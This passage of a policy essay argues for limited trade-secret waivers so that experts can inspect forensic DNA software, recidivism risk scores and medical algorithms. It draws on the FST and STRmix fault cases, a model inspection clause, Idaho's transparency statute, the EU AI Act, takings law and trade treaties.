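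Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people, but their published counts support this only weakly. FST wrongly implicated someone in 23 comparisons with the function and in 23 without it, so the function seems to have changed whom FST wrongly implicated more than how many people. The team, which includes the defense's code reviewer and two defense lawyers, themselves call the number of affected results modest and found no sign of a deliberate attempt to harm defendants. The lab continued to defend FST and called the reviewer's criticisms cosmetic.

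The more serious finding is that the lab changed an approved program, used it in about 1,350 cases, and did not tell the people who were supposed to check it. An expert could have discovered this without the whole code, because a log of changes since the last validation would have shown her where to look.

### How outsiders found faults in STRmix

By May 2024, STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* listed fifteen coding faults that had affected its likelihood ratios. An outside laboratory found the earliest fault by repeating calculations by hand. Another emerged in December 2014, after Queensland's health department raised a case with a laboratory in South Australia. By the developer's account, then, outsiders found both faults without inspecting the source code.

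The users who found the two faults had information to work from, however. In a statement about the faults, STRmix (2016) says that users continue to check the software because its formulas are published and each result comes with diagnostic information. A laboratory needs the formulas to repeat a calculation by hand.

The South Australian laboratory found that the later fault could have affected 15 of about 17,000 calculations, and it reissued five statements to the courts. In the largest correction, a likelihood ratio fell from about 13 million to about 500,000. A jury would probably treat both numbers as overwhelming evidence, but the same proportional drop could matter a great deal if the ratio started at 20.

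Faults this rare are easy to miss in testing. The chance that 439 samples, the number in New York's validation study, would include none that reveals this one is

(1 − 15/17,000)⁴³⁹ ≈ 0.68

so a study of that size would miss the fault about two times in three, assuming that the test samples resemble real ones. FST's function was not rare at all, but a tester could easily have overlooked it for a different reason. The program still produced a plausible number, and nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a mixture. Matthews and colleagues could see the effect because they had the code and could switch the function off.

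### A model waiver

These cases suggest terms like the following:

| Subject | Model clause |
|---|---|
| Inspectors | The defendant, patient or deployer may choose an expert, and a regulator may send its own. Nobody who works for a competitor may inspect. If the developer objects to a particular expert, a judge or other neutral official decides within a week. |
| Inputs | The person affected receives all of her own inputs and may have the software rerun with any answer she disputes. She may show the results to anyone. |
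| Weights, data and logs | The expert sees the weights or rules, the validation data without names, the known errors, and every change since the last validation. She also gets a copy of the program to run on her own test cases. |
| Source code | The expert may see the code once she explains what question the other material leaves open. |
| Purpose | She may check this result and the developer's claims about the system. She may use what she learns in later cases on the same terms, but not to build a product. |
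| Security | She works on a secure computer without an internet connection and may print what she reasonably needs. The developer may not watch her. |
| Publication | She may publish the nature and size of a fault after giving the developer 30 days to respond, but not the code or the weights. |
| Leaks | A court may punish a deliberate leak as contempt. The expert must also pay for losses the developer can prove, and may not inspect again. |
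| Correction | The developer must tell every deployer about a confirmed fault. Each deployer must rerun the affected cases and inform the people concerned. |

Most of the security terms come from patent litigation. *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (2025), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, describes an order that allowed only outside lawyers, experts and court staff to see the code, on a secure computer, and barred the companies' own employees. The order also limited printouts to what the other side reasonably needed for court papers and expert reports.

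STRmix's agreements with defense experts are another precedent. STRmix (2020) offers inspection of protected material for a pending case, under the agreement and a separate access policy. A shorter version, STRmix (2021), requires the expert to acknowledge that she will use what she sees for that case "and for no other purpose". This protects the company, but an expert who finds a fault while working for one defendant may be unable to use it for the next. The model clause deliberately sets looser limits on how the expert may use what she sees.

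The clause on leaks is also looser, requiring the expert to compensate the developer only for proven losses. In New Jersey, TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, wanted Corey Pickett's expert to accept an automatic $1 million penalty, which few experts who work for public defenders could risk. Compensation for proven losses still gives experts a strong reason to be careful, since the developer could prove large losses if a competitor copied its product.

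The right to rerun the tool with a disputed answer changed must be limited, because anyone who could change every answer as often as she liked could work out the weights of a simple formula. The clause therefore covers only answers that the person actually disputes, and Rodríguez would have needed one rerun.

In medicine, patients will rarely hire an expert themselves. A woman whose insurer stops paying for her nursing home on Friday needs the data the software used about her by Wednesday, and a code review next spring would come too late. The hospital or regulator is better placed to arrange the inspection, ideally before anyone uses the software on patients.

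### The price of an inspection

A separate review for every defendant would be wasteful. Suppose a review takes an expert 100 hours at $300 an hour, or $30,000 in total. Separate reviews for all 1,350 FST cases would have cost $40.5 million. A single review that all the defendants could use would have cost about $22 per case.

Sharing the results also reduces the risk of leaks. Cybergenetics, in asking a Virginia court to reconsider an order to provide its source code, reported that the state's laboratory had used TrueAllele in more than 800 criminal cases. If an inspection had one chance in a thousand of causing a leak, 800 separate inspections would have a

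1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55 percent

chance of causing at least one. The company's worry about repeated disclosure is therefore reasonable, even if each expert is trustworthy. It is a good argument for letting experts share findings, and a poor one for refusing the first inspection.

A shared review can still miss a fault that affects only unusual cases, so a defendant who can point to something unusual about his sample or record should be able to get his own expert. Anyone whose case comes after a major software update should be able to get one too.

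### Idaho's public inspection and Europe's private kind

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically promoting transparency in pretrial risk tools, according to the privacy advocacy group EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019). The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools*, requires everything the builder used to build or validate such a tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered a score, the parties to the criminal case may review all the calculations and data behind it. No builder or user may invoke trade secrecy to block discovery of the building and validation material in a criminal or civil case.

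The text in Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026) is the same. The statute covers only recommendations about bail and conditions of release, so it would not have helped Eric Loomis at sentencing or Rodríguez before a parole board. It has no exception for personal information, although the records used to build a tool describe real people's arrests. Other privacy laws may protect that information, but a state that copies the statute should say so expressly.

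The European Union's AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Article 74 gives regulators access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training and testing data. Under Article 74(13), they can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only if tests and audits based on the developer's material have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only strictly necessary data.

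This lets very few people see the code, and it excludes defendants and patients. Allowing inspection of the code only as a last resort could also leave a fault like FST's in place. The program had passed its validation study, so a regulator might have seen no reason to inspect the code. The regulator could reply that tests are never sufficient when nobody knows the true answer, and access to the code will depend largely on whether courts accept this argument. Nobody will know soon, because the duties for risk scores do not apply until December 2027.

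### What a buyer can demand

A government can often get a waiver more easily by contract than by statute, because the developer wants the sale. Matthews and colleagues recommend that public laboratories require, or strongly prefer, DNA software that comes with test plans and results, design documents and a record of bugs and changes. They also want developers to pay outsiders who find faults, and want terms that prevent independent review or publication removed from contracts.

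Partnership on AI, a coalition that includes technology companies and advocacy groups, goes further in *Requirement 8*. It says governments should not use any proprietary risk assessment whose developer relies on trade secrecy to prevent transparency, because these tools embody policy decisions and should be as open as any law or rule of court.

A county with a small budget may not feel able to reject the only supplier it knows. But it can start by asking for a log of changes and the right to publish error rates. These place almost no burden on the developer, so a refusal would be informative.

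### Doing without the secret

A simpler possibility for the courts is to use a risk score with a formula that anyone can read. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, cite several studies in which simple models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complicated ones. A judge could memorize some of these models and work out a score without a calculator. COMPAS can require up to 137 inputs, so there are many more chances for an unnoticed typing error.

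Rudin and colleagues also show how secrecy misleads researchers. Northpointe's published formula subtracts a fixed amount for each year of a person's age and for each year of age at first arrest. For someone whose first arrest is the current one, the two ages are equal. If all his other inputs have their lowest value, his score should be

score = −(w₁ + w₂) × age

plus, at most, a constant. On a graph of scores against age, these people should form the bottom edge, and the edge should be a straight line. In data from Broward County, Florida, it was curved.

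This suggests that COMPAS did not work there as Northpointe's documentation described. ProPublica's journalists concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, but Rudin and colleagues argue that this conclusion was invalid because it relied on a different assumption about age. Rudin and colleagues' own reconstruction assumes that, at most ages, someone had the lowest possible inputs, and they could check this only in part. Only the developer could settle how COMPAS used age, because the formula was not public.

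The usual defense of secrecy is that it rewards research. Rudin and colleagues accept that COMPAS took years of work but point out that academics have produced equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. Accuracy on past data does not guarantee that a model is useful, though. The PSA, whose formula is also public, did not measurably improve bail decisions in Dane County.

The argument does not apply as easily to medicine. Software that reads mammograms has millions of weights, and publishing them would not let a patient check her result. Collecting and labeling the scans is also expensive, so a company has more to lose from unrestricted disclosure. A limited waiver is more useful for such software than for a bail score that a public formula could replace.

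### Lost investment and leaks

Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, has told courts that disclosing the code would let competitors copy the secrets that keep his company solvent. In Pennsylvania, Michael Robinson asked for access to the code while facing the death penalty. The judge refused, partly because Perlin might decline to testify for the prosecution if she ordered disclosure, but a jury still acquitted Robinson.

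His main competitor, STRmix, claimed 54 percent of the American market in 2017 while offering defense experts its code, which makes the fear of ruin less convincing. John Buckleton, one of its developers, told Wexler that training and support mattered more to its success than the code did. HunchLab, which makes software that predicts where crimes will happen, used open-source code and gave a similar explanation for its success. These are companies' accounts of their own success, and they would not reassure a developer that sells nothing except its model. But under a limited waiver, that developer would give its code to a supervised expert, not to its competitors.

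Leaks could still happen, particularly in a field so small that the best expert may later work for a competitor. A court can fine whoever leaks a secret, but it cannot restore the secrecy. Coca-Cola once conceded disputed facts in a lawsuit rather than obey a judge's order to reveal its formula. Buckleton acknowledged the risk of a leak and said that his company would accept it. Before imposing that risk on an unwilling developer, a court should at least have good reason to think that the material is relevant.

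### Gaming the score

If people know how a score works, some will try to manipulate it. Defendants cannot change their age or past arrests, but the COMPAS questionnaire also includes a question about how hard it is for them to find a job above minimum wage, and a defendant who knew how that answer was weighted could choose the one that lowers the score. A nursing home that understood a length-of-stay model might exaggerate the symptoms that lengthen the predicted stay.

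Confidential inspection largely avoids this problem because the expert may not pass on the weights. A fully public formula does not avoid it, so it should rely on facts that someone can verify. Answers that are easy to fake are a weak basis for jailing someone even when their weights are secret. Some attempts to improve a score are welcome. If a defendant enrolls in drug treatment to lower his score, and the treatment works, the public is safer.

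### Property and the Constitution

The American Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data from those years. When Monsanto submitted data after 1978, it knew that the agency could disclose some of the data and accepted this in return for permission to sell, so disclosure on those terms was not a taking.

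The ruling gives some support to a waiver that a government announces in advance. A developer that sells COMPAS to a state next year, knowing that experts may inspect it, has accepted inspection in exchange for the sale. A state would have a weaker case if it had promised secrecy in an existing contract and then published the weights. Limited inspection is also easier to defend than publication because it preserves most of the secret's value.

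xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is testing how far this protection reaches. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Julius Hattingh, a commentator for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that xAI considers this a forced disclosure of its trade secrets, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries.

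On March 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. xAI had described its secrets too abstractly to support its claim that California was taking its property, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and did not uphold the law's constitutionality, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

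xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in support of transparency on July 22, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an AI policy group, said an opinion was expected later in the year. A ruling for xAI would threaten statutes like Idaho's more than confidential inspection, since both Idaho and California make information public. It might not affect procurement at all, because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the contract.

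### Trade treaties

Some trade agreements restrict a government's power to demand source code. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars a member country from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using its software. A Canadian developer could therefore object if an American state allowed only software whose code it had inspected.

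The treaty still allows a well-designed waiver. The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a court system can put an inspection clause in its contract. The chapter also lets regulators and courts order a company to make code available to a regulatory body for a specific investigation or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against leaks. That wording does not mention access for a defendant's own expert, so it suits a government inspector better. Negotiators of future agreements could easily add such experts.

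### What stays hidden after a confidential inspection

Defendants have reason to complain that limited waivers reveal too little, even though developers already object to how much they disclose. In the New York case, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the crime lab to give the FST code to lawyers for Kevin Johnson, who was charged with possessing guns, but she barred them and their experts from discussing or sharing it. Nathaniel Adams, who reviewed the code, could publish only a partly redacted statement. Other people whose cases had involved FST could read that its correctness was in doubt, but not exactly why.

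ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order, and in October 2017 she did. The lab did not object, and its lawyer wrote that the redactions had made misunderstandings of the code worse. A confidential review had already found the function, but Matthews and colleagues could run FST and measure the function's effect only after the code was published. They found evidence that the effect was smaller than some critics had feared.

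The model waiver would have let Adams publish the nature of the fault after 30 days and required the lab to notify the people affected. It would not have let an unrelated team test the program. A developer could partly address this by giving several independent teams copies they can run under the same terms, but journalists and graduate students, who sometimes ask the best questions, would still be left out.

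Some objections apply even when the software works as designed. Suppose a county's bail score gives so much weight to youth that a 19-year-old with one arrest is rated a higher risk than a 45-year-old with four. An expert under a confidentiality agreement can confirm that the software applies this weight correctly, but she cannot tell the county's voters what the weight is, so they cannot decide whether they want it.
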